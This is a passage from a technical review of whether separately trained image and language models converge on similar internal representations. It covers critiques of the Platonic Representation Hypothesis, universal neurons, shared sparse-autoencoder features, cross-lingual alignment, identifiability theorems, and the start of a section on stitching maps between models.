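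In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, showed that the tree is a weaker test of global structure than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link from that item with this one would make the tree shorter. In their data, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the image and language models shared. The remaining shared links, which join separate clusters, were more common than expected by chance, but the researchers could not establish that they increase with model size. The near-perfect correlation is therefore roughly what one would expect from measuring nearly the same thing twice, and the case for global convergence of relations is much weaker than You and colleagues suggest.

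Shi and colleagues propose more broadly, in their Lattice Representation Hypothesis, that these studies disagree because their tests differ in strength. If two models agree exactly on all distances between items, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. Agreement on neighbours does not imply agreement on the tree, or vice versa. On this view, the Platonic hypothesis is a claim of agreement on the strongest test, but its main evidence comes from a weak one.

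They also measured how quickly overlap falls when $k$ stays at 10 and the dataset grows, here from 256 to 16,384 photographs. If overlap is proportional to $n^{s}$, the slope $s$ is −1 for unrelated models and 0 for models whose overlap holds steady:

| Pair of models | Median slope |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different random seeds | −0.01 |
| Two image models | −0.21 |
| Image model and language model | −0.57 |

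For image-language pairs, overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the comparison, which is a good reason not to compare scores from datasets of different sizes. But the results still support Koepke and colleagues' main point, because overlap falls faster between an image model and a language model than between two image models as the comparison becomes finer.

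### Layers and preprocessing

Shi and colleagues also challenge the finding that calibration removes the trend in CKA. Gröger and colleagues compare the highest score over all pairs of layers with the highest score after each shuffle. But the chance level of CKA varies between layers, because it depends on how many directions share the variance.

Suppose the best layer of a small language model has a CKA of 0.25 with an image model, and the best layer of a large one has 0.35. Both layers would score 0.05 by chance. If the large model also has another layer that would score 0.25 by chance, that layer will usually have the highest CKA after a shuffle, so the threshold for the whole model rises to about 0.25. The large model's calibrated score is then $(0.35 - 0.25)/0.75 = 0.13$, while the small model's is $(0.25 - 0.05)/0.95 = 0.21$. The small model scores higher after calibration, even though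 the large model's best layer is more similar to the image model.

Something like this happens in real models. The table gives the correlation between model size and the highest CKA over layers, averaged over image models.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
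| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived in Pythia, where CKA rose faster than the threshold. At a fixed middle or final layer, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The shuffled maximum is still a valid test of whether any layers of two models are related, but a poor way to rank models by similarity.

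Their explanation isn't complete either. They expected the LLaMA-1 trend to hold when they calibrated each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum, but it reversed again. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families also had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend.

Shi and colleagues' most worrying result is that preprocessing affects neighbour overlap as well as CKA. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activation values before rescaling each vector to length one. With trimming, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues rescaled the vectors without trimming, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92, so larger models looked less similar to image models. This result covers one model family at one depth, but a claim about how representations change with scale should not depend on whether researchers trim a few extreme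 values.

### Later work by the original authors

Phillip Isola, one of the original authors, discussed his disagreements with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him in their paper. Brian Cheung, another original author, co-wrote *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about which pictures produce the agreement and does not address the critiques.

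The researchers rotated the representations of four large image models into a common space and measured how far apart the models placed each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. The image models' similarity to language models was up to twice as high on pictures where the image models agreed with each other as on pictures where they disagreed. Dropping the quarter of the pictures with the most disagreement raised the similarity for every pair of models. An average score over a dataset therefore hides a lot of variation and depends partly on which pictures the researchers include. It is still unknown what the agreed-upon pictures have in common.

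### Video, sound and world models

The results for video are similar to those for pictures. Gröger et al. found that neighbour overlap with language models rose with scale for the two larger VideoMAE video models, while calibrated CKA showed no trend. With the smaller VideoMAE models, better language models made little difference, which suggests that a weak video model limits the overlap. You et al. found shared neighbours and shared tree links in all 143 of their video-text pairs, again with much weaker agreement on distances.

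Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 100,000 videos or sound recordings with captions. As with pictures, overlap fell as the pool grew when $k$ was small and fixed, and stayed level when $k$ was 1% of the pool. Better language models had slightly higher overlap with the video model but not with the audio model. The captions for the sounds were very short, which might explain why overlap with the audio model didn't rise.

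World models are networks that predict how an environment will change after an action, such as how a rope will move when a robot pushes it. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of predictor on top of four types of image model in five simulated environments. They measured how similar each predictor's neighbour lists were to those of a reference predictor built on a small DINOv2.

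Predictors built on two of the other image models, SigLIP and MAE, generally became more similar to the reference during training. This similarity usually dropped in the first stage and then recovered, while the predictors didn't generally become more like their own image models, so it wasn't just carried over from those models. The researchers could also connect layers from some pairs of predictors through a small trained network with limited loss in planning performance.

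This is weaker evidence for the Platonic hypothesis than a comparison between images and text, since all the predictors had the same architecture, objective and environments. Even so, the predictor built on ResNet, an older type of image network, stayed far from the reference. Li and colleagues attribute this to ResNet's architecture, since the other image models are transformers. But the ResNet-based predictor was also much worse at several tasks, so its representation might differ only because the model is weak. For example, it succeeded 26% of the time at pushing an object into place, compared with 90% for the reference.

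## Do separately trained language models converge?

Two language models can process the same text, so researchers can compare them more closely than they can compare an image model with a language model. They can look for a counterpart in one model to a particular unit in the other. Some researchers match single neurons, some match features from separate sparse autoencoders, and some train one dictionary of features for several models at once.

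### Matching single neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, that differed only in their random seeds. They recorded each neuron's activations on 100 million tokens, then searched another copy for the neuron whose activations correlated with them best. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance, so they subtracted a baseline:

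$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the same quantity after a random rotation mixes the neurons within each layer of $m$. The rotation preserves the layer's information, so the difference shows whether both models represent a property in a single neuron rather than just somewhere in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its score exceeded 0.5.

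In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) than to GPT-2 medium (about 355 million).

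Universal neurons are often not abstract. The most common type is active on one particular word or piece of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters each have their own universal neuron. Others are active on plurals, medical text or places in Japan.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while switching off all the other neurons reportedly changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe, since the other neurons make up about 94% of the total, and it needs an independent check.

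### Matching autoencoder features

These low shares may only show that neurons are the wrong unit to compare, because they are typically polysemantic. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) instead compared features in Pythia-160M, a transformer, with features in a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, which has no attention layers and instead carries a running summary of earlier text from token to token. For each Pythia feature, the paper found the Mamba feature with the most similar activations on a million tokens. The correlation between these paired features averaged 0.74, and it was above 0.95 for more than 30% of Pythia's features. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

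They also ran the same search on pairs that ought to match better:

| Pythia-160M's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same model | 0.81 |
| A copy of Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the autoencoder accounts for most of the drop from a perfect score of 1. Training the language model from a new seed lowers the score by another 0.05, and using a different architecture by only 0.02 more.

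The closest matches were simple features, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a single word. Features for broader themes mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features can track the same theme but respond most strongly to different passages, which lowers the correlation. But complexity lowered the correlation less when they retrained only the autoencoder, so part of the drop probably comes from a real difference between the models. If so, the features that two models share most reliably are the least abstract.

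In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues matched features between related models, such as the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They paired each feature with its best-correlated counterpart, then discarded pairs that were active mainly on spaces and punctuation, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs that were not one-to-one. About 20% of pairs usually remained, but only 7% did for two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each.

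The surviving features also had somewhat similar arrangements in the two models. For one pair of middle layers in the Gemma 2 models, a variant of canonical correlation analysis, which allows one set of features to be stretched to fit the other, gave a similarity of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The match was much weaker under RSA (0.195), which doesn't allow stretching.

The 20% and 7% figures don't show that sharing declines with model size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders trained on one model from different seeds share fewer features as their dictionaries grow, and that the overlap is much lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama than for smaller models. A large model can therefore seem to share less with other models because autoencoders trained on it share fewer features with each other. *Unstable Features,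 Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features reappearing across seeds carry most of the useful signal, while the others mostly activate rarely and respond to surface wording. The unstable features also occupy much the same region of activation space in each run, so different runs seem to divide up that region differently.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of several models together, so feature 500 is the same feature in all of them and there is no need to match features between models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to four models of about 1 billion parameters from different developers: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Because these models split text into tokens differently, the researchers first lined up stretches of text that ended at the same point in all four.

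Each model $m$ has its own encoder, which produces a list $a_m$ of strengths for the shared features. The system then selects the 128 features with the highest combined strength:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_{m} \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right)$$

Dividing by the length of $a_m$ keeps a model with large activations from dominating the selection. In about half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary later works for a single model. Each model's decoder has to rebuild that model's activations from that model's own strengths and also from those of the other models.

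The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the four models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. An ordinary crosscoder explained 57.4%, partly because it did very poorly on Gemma-3. When 128 features were selected separately for each model on the same text, an average of 59 were common to all four.

That 59 does not measure how much the models share naturally, because training penalises the dictionary whenever one model's features fail to rebuild another's activations. As a better test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another developer. This explained as much of the variance in Hunyuan's activations as an autoencoder trained specifically for it. The new encoder and decoder may have absorbed some differences between the models, but a shared set of features clearly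 works for models of this size.

These studies do not show that the share of matched units rises with model size. The share of matched neurons stays flat or falls as models grow, and autoencoder instability distorts the figures for features. Ognev and colleagues did not test models much larger than 1 billion parameters.

### Models trained on different languages

Pythia-160M and Mamba learned from the same text collection, the Pile, and use the same tokens, so their similar features could simply reflect their shared data. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) tested models that had no training documents in common. These were the Goldfish models, each trained on its own corpus in a single language. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora.

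One study compared the final layers of pairs of models given translations of the same sentences. Across 36 language pairs, CKA averaged 0.78 for correctly paired sentences and 0.17 for shuffled ones. It was higher for related languages, at 0.82 for English and German against 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. For individual words, it averaged only 0.38.

CKA doesn't say how to get from one model's space to the other's, so the researchers also looked for a rotation $W$ that would carry the vectors $X$ from one model onto the vectors $Y$ from another:

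$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2 = UV^\top, \quad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = X^\top Y$$

The rotation was fitted on about 4,000 translated sentence pairs per language pair and tested on held-out sentences. After rotation, the nearest vector in the second model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. More flexible maps came closer to the target vectors on average but matched the correct translation less often, about 81% of the time. The rotation still left about 31% of the original squared error, so the two spaces are similar but far from identical.

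Zhou and colleagues then tested whether a model could use a rotated vector. They ran the English model on a sentence about one country's capital and saved its vectors for the country's name. They rotated these vectors and inserted them into the German model while it processed a sentence about a different country. This raised the German model's probability for the first country's capital in 85% of cases. Random vectors raised it about half the time, and the German model's own vectors for the first country raised it 98% of the time. Across five target languages, the rotated vectors raised the probability in 66–85% of cases.

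The researchers describe this as flipping the prediction, which is too strong. They count any rise in probability as a success, however small, so the German model might still have given its original answer. They also chose the starting layer for the insertion separately for each language to get the best results. With a fixed starting layer, the rotation beat random vectors on all seven kinds of fact, but clearly on only four.

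To check that the similarity didn't come from the Goldfish design, they compared five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters built by different groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Average CKA was 0.71, against 0.18 for shuffled sentences. The retrieval and insertion results come only from the smaller Goldfish models. The larger models' agreement was measured only by CKA, so it may be coarse.

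The Goldfish models also give some evidence about scale. CKA rose with each increase in training data, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes all had 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes all had 125 million, so the rise within each of these pairs came from the additional data. None of these comparisons varies the number of parameters while holding the data fixed.

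### How a second language changes English concepts

Another August 2026 study, *Double Trouble* by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, found differences that this kind of alignment can hide. Its 40 models each had 310 million parameters and shared the same architecture, tokens and training recipe. Some learned only English, while others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German.

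They used 3,000 common English words to find the best rotation between an English-only model and a bilingual one. Then they took 1,000 other English concepts and measured where each fell along 50 contrasts, such as red to white or individualism to collectivism. For example, a second language might move "wedding dress" towards red. For contrast $i$, the disagreement between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{w\in C}\left|\,x_w^a\cdot \hat u_i^a - x_w^b\cdot \hat u_i^b\,\right|$$

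where $C$ is the set of concepts, $x_w$ is the vector for concept $w$, and $\hat u_i$ is the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. Two English-only models with different seeds also disagree somewhat, so the researchers subtracted that amount.

In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models disagreed with the English-only models by more than different random seeds could explain, though some single-language estimates were uncertain. The median excess disagreement was 0.16 when both models had seen the same amount of English. It was 0.53 when both had trained for the same number of steps, but the bilingual model had then seen only half as much English. The two models can't be matched on both at once, because the second language takes up training steps.

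The excess disagreement was present at the first checkpoint, after 500 steps, and remained until training ended at 3,000. That is only about 100 million tokens, so much longer training might still reduce it. The disagreement was largest in the middle layers, where multilingual models tend to share the most features between languages. If English and Chinese text train the same middle-layer features, Chinese text should affect English concepts there.

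These results are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' findings. In the bilingual experiment, each concept's nearest neighbours changed very little, with an average excess disagreement of only 0.015, against 0.386 on the contrasts. A test of whether translated sentences end up close together could easily miss the shifts on the contrasts. But Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each bilingual condition and did not test whether these shifts affect what the models write.

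### Shared data and copied recipes

Language models could resemble each other because developers train on the same web pages and copy each other's methods. Zhou and colleagues showed that models can be broadly similar without sharing training documents. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that giving two models separate English documents didn't consistently make them more or less alike. Shared topics may matter more than shared documents, since even separate corpora describe the same countries, people and events.

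Shared design seems to explain little of the broad similarity between small models. On the same set of sentences, average CKA was 0.78 between Goldfish models, which share a design, and 0.71 between the five models from different groups. The languages also differed, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of shared design. All five models are transformers that predict the next token, and Pythia and Mamba share that objective despite their different architectures. None of these experiments varies the objective or covers the largest commercial models, so they can't show how much overlapping data and methods contribute to similarity among those models.

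### Similar features and similar mistakes

Two models can have the same feature and use it differently. In the shared dictionary, scores for how clearly a label describes a feature had correlations above 0.9 between models, but scores for the feature's role in processing text and producing output had correlations of only about 0.5. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models share concepts but compute with them in ways that are partly specific to each model.

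Whether more capable models make more similar mistakes is therefore a separate question, and it matters when developers use one model to check another. Raw agreement is a misleading measure of shared mistakes because it rises with accuracy. If two models with independent errors answer multiple-choice questions with four options, they will give the same answer on about 41% of questions when both are right 60% of the time, and on about 81% when both are right 90% of the time. In both cases, they share no more errors than chance would produce.

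A better measure looks only at questions that both models get wrong. With three wrong options and independent errors, they would pick the same one about a third of the time. A higher rate would suggest shared errors, but not necessarily shared representations, because one wrong option may be especially tempting or both models may have learned a false claim that appears on many web pages. The experiments on neurons, features and rotations don't compare wrong answers, so they can't show whether models with similar representations of text also make similar mistakes.

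## Why training might push models towards the same representation

Shared data and copied methods may explain some of the similarity between models, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect it. Huh and colleagues name three pressures towards convergence and derive convergence mathematically for an idealized learner. Separate theorems describe when two models that make the same predictions must have related representations.

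### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Training searches for a function with low error on the data among those the network can compute, usually with some preference for simple ones. Huh and colleagues give a reason for convergence based on each part of this process: the data, the range of functions and the preference for simplicity.

Every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations will do well on a thousand tasks than on ten. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis. Next-token prediction is demanding because it amounts to many tasks at once.

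But tasks constrain only a network's outputs, and many internal representations can produce the same outputs. An invertible linear map can change the distances between items without changing any answer, because the next layer can undo it. Adding more tasks does not remove this freedom. Huh and colleagues also limit their claim to systems that do many things well. Narrow systems, such as a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane, may have little in common.

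The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to reach the best possible representation because they can compute more functions. A small network may be unable to compute it, and two small networks may learn different approximations. This assumes that there is a single best representation. If several are equally good, a larger network can reach more of them, and representations might become more varied with size.

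Small experiments favour the hypothesis, despite the weakness of the argument. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When they kept the data fixed and increased the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192, the two networks' representations became more similar, meaning that a linear function could map one more closely onto the other.

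Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks favour simple fits to the data, and that this preference grows with size. That would make a billion-parameter network less likely to fit the data in some needlessly complicated way of its own. The preference comes partly from explicit penalties, such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and partly from training itself. But "simple" may mean different things for different architectures and training procedures, so two networks could each find their simplest solution and still differ.

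Shi and colleagues show how training can push models towards the same representation in a linear autoencoder, which multiplies its input by a matrix $E$ to get a code and multiplies the code by a matrix $D$ to rebuild the input. Replacing $E$ with $ME$ and $D$ with $DM^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible $M$, but usually changes the distances between codes. Shi and colleagues prove that the training procedure determines $M$, and therefore whether separate runs agree on distances. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions for this model. Several of these predictions failed in ordinary trained networks, which don't meet the theorem's assumptions, so it is unclear how much the result matters for large models.

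### The co-occurrence argument

For their mathematical argument, Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of separate events. A camera records each event as a picture, and a writer records it as a word. A contrastive learner is a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. In this argument, it scores each pair by the inner product of the two representations, $f(a)\cdot f(b)$.

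1. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability of drawing $a$ and $b$ as a nearby pair. The probability of drawing them as a random pair is $P(a)P(b)$.
2. If a share $p$ of the training pairs are nearby pairs, the odds that the pair $(a,b)$ is one of them are $p\,P(a,b)$ to $(1-p)\,P(a)P(b)$.
3. The learner's error is lowest when its score equals the logarithm of these odds:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

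4. The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two events. It is positive if they occur together more often than chance and negative if they do so less often. The second term is the same for every pair.
5. If each medium gives every event its own label, the labels do not affect the probabilities. An image learner and a text learner therefore end up with the same similarities, apart from a constant.
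6. The squared distance between two representations is $f(a)\cdot f(a) + f(b)\cdot f(b) - 2f(a)\cdot f(b)$. The constant cancels, so the two learners also agree on every distance.

Suppose the events are seeing the sea ($A$, probability 0.5), a gull ($B$, 0.3) and a pigeon ($C$, 0.2). The sea and the gull have a joint probability of 0.2, so their PMI is $\ln(0.2/0.15) = 0.29$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This value is the same whether the observations are photographs, English words or French words. The sea and the pigeon have a joint probability of 0.1, so their PMI is $\ln(0.1/0.1) = 0$.

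Suppose the captions use "bird" for both gulls and pigeons. "Bird" has probability 0.5 and joint probability 0.3 with the sea, so the PMI is $\ln(0.3/0.25) = 0.18$. A learner trained on these captions would assign 0.18 to both birds, while one trained on photographs would assign 0.29 to the gull and 0 to the pigeon. More parameters would not help the caption learner, because the captions don't contain the distinction. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly covers only one-to-one recordings.

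The example also breaks another condition. The three probabilities sum to 1, so the probability that both members of a nearby pair are the sea must be $0.5 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.2$, which gives a PMI of −0.22. For two gulls, the joint probability is at most 0.1 and the PMI at most 0.11. The squared distance between the sea and the gull would then be at most $-0.22 + 0.11 - 2(0.29) = -0.69$. A squared distance can't be negative, so no set of vectors has exactly these similarities. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is smooth enough, which requires events to occur near themselves much more often than near other events. This is plausible for video, where a gull in one frame is usually still there in the next.

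They tested the idea on colour. From CIFAR-10 they counted how often pairs of pixel colours appeared within four pixels of each other, computed the PMI, and arranged the colours in three dimensions to match it. They made a second arrangement from language models' representations of 20 colour words. Both roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. But colour is probably a favourable case, because colour words, unlike words such as "justice", correspond fairly directly to something in the pixels.

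Models trained on identical information can still learn different representations if their objectives differ. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that with enough data, learners with different contrastive objectives agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves, because each learns a different increasing function of the same co-occurrence relation. For example, if one learned a ratio and another learned its logarithm, they would rank pairs identically but space them differently.

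### What identical predictions imply

A model is identifiable if its behaviour is enough to determine what is inside it. Neural networks are not identifiable in this strict sense, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. Roeder and colleagues prove a weaker result for the last layer. It covers any model that predicts a token $y$ from a context $x$ by

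$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation and $g(y)$ is a learned output vector for each token. Most language models have this form. Let $f, g$ and $f', g'$ belong to two models of width $m$ that always assign the same probabilities.

1. For any two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$, the models agree on the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms removes the sum in the denominator:

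$$\big(g'(y_A)-g'(y_B)\big)\cdot f'(x) = \big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x)$$

2. Choose $m$ pairs of tokens and make the differences between their output vectors the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$.
3. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top f(x)$. The same matrix works for every $x$, so one representation is a linear transformation of the other.

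The requirement that these matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition. This requires at least $m+1$ tokens, which is easy to satisfy. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has a width of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Linear maps can change which items are neighbours. Suppose one model places "violin" at (0, 0), "cello" at (1, 0) and "tractor" at (0, 2), so the nearest item to "violin" is "cello". A second model multiplies the first coordinate of each item by 3 and divides the first coordinate of every output vector by 3. Its predictions are identical, but "cello" is now at (3, 0) and the nearest item to "violin" is "tractor". Identical predictions therefore don't guarantee high neighbour overlap or high CKA, but they do guarantee that any property a linear probe can read from one model's last layer can be read equally well from the other's.

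Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After allowing for linear maps, the models' last layers were much more similar to each other than three earlier layers were. The theorem does not apply to those earlier layers. It also assumes that models have equal widths, but the GPT-2 models differ in width. *All or None* (2024) extends the result to models of different widths by showing that an invertible linear map relates suitable subspaces of their representations.

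### When predictions are only nearly the same

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of how much two models differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra error from using one model's probabilities to predict outcomes that follow the other's. Pretraining lowers a model's KL divergence from the true distribution of the text by lowering its prediction error.

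Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like while their representations stay far from linearly related. In two dimensions, we can picture their construction as labels arranged around a circle, with each image's vector pointing towards its correct label. A second model shuffles the labels around the circle and moves the image vectors with them. Each image still gets the same label from both models, but "truck" may sit between "car" and "ship" in one and between "car" and "horse" in the other.

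Lengthening the label vectors in both models makes each model more certain of its top label, and the probabilities on which they disagree shrink towards zero. The image vectors don't change. The table gives results from a simulation, where a mean canonical correlation of 1 would indicate a perfect linear relationship.

| Length of label vectors | KL | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
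| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls almost to zero because it gives little weight to labels to which both models assign very low probabilities. But those probabilities hold much of the information about how the representation is arranged.

Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, and the neighbours of "truck" differed in the way just described. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without making nearly the same predictions. Their last layers also had only two dimensions, which is very little room for ten categories. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

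A stricter measure of difference gives a more encouraging result. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Their distance $d$ is the root mean square difference between two models' logit vectors, and it counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. They prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\,\mu}$$

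where $m$ is the width and $\mu$ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the $m$ directions in which they vary. If the difference between the models is small compared with this variance, their last layers must be close to linearly related.

A small KL implies a small logit distance only if no token's probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least $\tau$, the squared logit distance $d^2$ is at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be no larger than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. For a KL of 0.001, the bound would then allow a $d^2$ of over 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound's dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved much.

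They also tested this by distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher's outputs. On photographs from 100 categories, students that minimised KL were 48% accurate, and those that matched logits were 49% accurate. The mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.52 for the KL-trained students and about 0.77 for the logit-matched ones. On images of birds, linear probes could read attributes such as crest colour from the KL-trained students only slightly better than chance. These are small image models, but the results show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in what information is easy to read from their representations.

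Models with similar logits may also have to use their input in similar ways. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) gives a theorem that if two sufficiently smooth language models' logits stay close when any single input position changes slightly, the models also nearly agree on how much each token influences the output. In the paper's experiments, pairs of models with closer logits agreed more on this influence and on attention.

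### Middle layers and the real world

Most of the evidence for shared features comes from middle layers, which Roeder's theorem does not cover. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove a result for these layers. If training determines a network's outputs, it also determines an earlier layer up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

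$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

Here $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model, and $1+L$ limits how much the later layers can locally stretch or shrink distances. The square root is 0.14 at $L = 0.01$, 0.46 at $L = 0.1$ and 1.73 at $L = 1$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows.

Nelson and colleagues say that this condition is difficult to test, though common training methods push networks towards preserving distances. Language models may often violate it. If a model gives nearly the same continuation for two wordings of one fact, its later layers may have to shrink whatever distance remains between the representations of those wordings. The more the later layers shrink such distances, the weaker the guarantee for the layers before them.

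They also distinguish two properties that discussions of convergence tend to conflate. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. Statistical identifiability corresponds to the Anna Karenina scenario, and the Platonic hypothesis needs something like structural identifiability as well. Their proof of structural identifiability requires an extra assumption about how the world produces the data, which agreement between models cannot establish.

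### What theory predicts

The best-supported prediction is that if two models share a vocabulary and their logits are close enough, a nearly linear map should connect their last layers. This doesn't apply to an image model and a language model, which have no outputs in common, so the argument that they converge relies on co-occurrence, meaning which things tend to appear together.

The co-occurrence argument predicts equal distances, but You and colleagues found that image and language models agree much more on neighbours than on distances. Shi and colleagues' result on different objectives fits this finding better, since models that agree on the order of distances also agree on neighbours. But their result would still predict much higher neighbour overlap than researchers observe. Captions that leave out distinctions visible in the pictures could explain some of the shortfall, as in the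 gull and pigeon example.

None of these theorems makes convergence depend directly on the number of parameters. Size would help if larger models had more similar logits or approximated co-occurrence statistics better, and both are plausible. But a larger model could also lower its prediction error while its logits for unlikely tokens stayed quite different from another model's.

A reproducible representation can still be inaccurate or unfair. Roeder and colleagues warn that models may learn biased representations that are fixed for a particular dataset and task. If so, training another model on the same data would tend to reproduce the bias.

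## Carrying probes, steering vectors and adversarial inputs from one model to another

If a linear map connects two models' representations, researchers should be able to use it to move probes and steering vectors between the models. For example, they could find a direction for truthfulness in one model, convert it with the map, and use it in the other. This is a harder test of shared representation than a similarity score, because the converted direction has to work inside the second model. It might also save researchers from searching a larger model for a direction they have already found in a small, well-studied one.

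### Fitting a stitching map

A stitching map is a learned, usually linear, function from one model's activation space to another's. To fit one, researchers choose a layer in each model, run both models on the same texts, and record the vectors $h_A(x)$ and $h_B(x)$. They then look for the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that best predict model B's vectors from model A's:

$$(M_{A\to B},\, b) = \arg\min_{M,b}\ \sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert M\rVert_F^2$$

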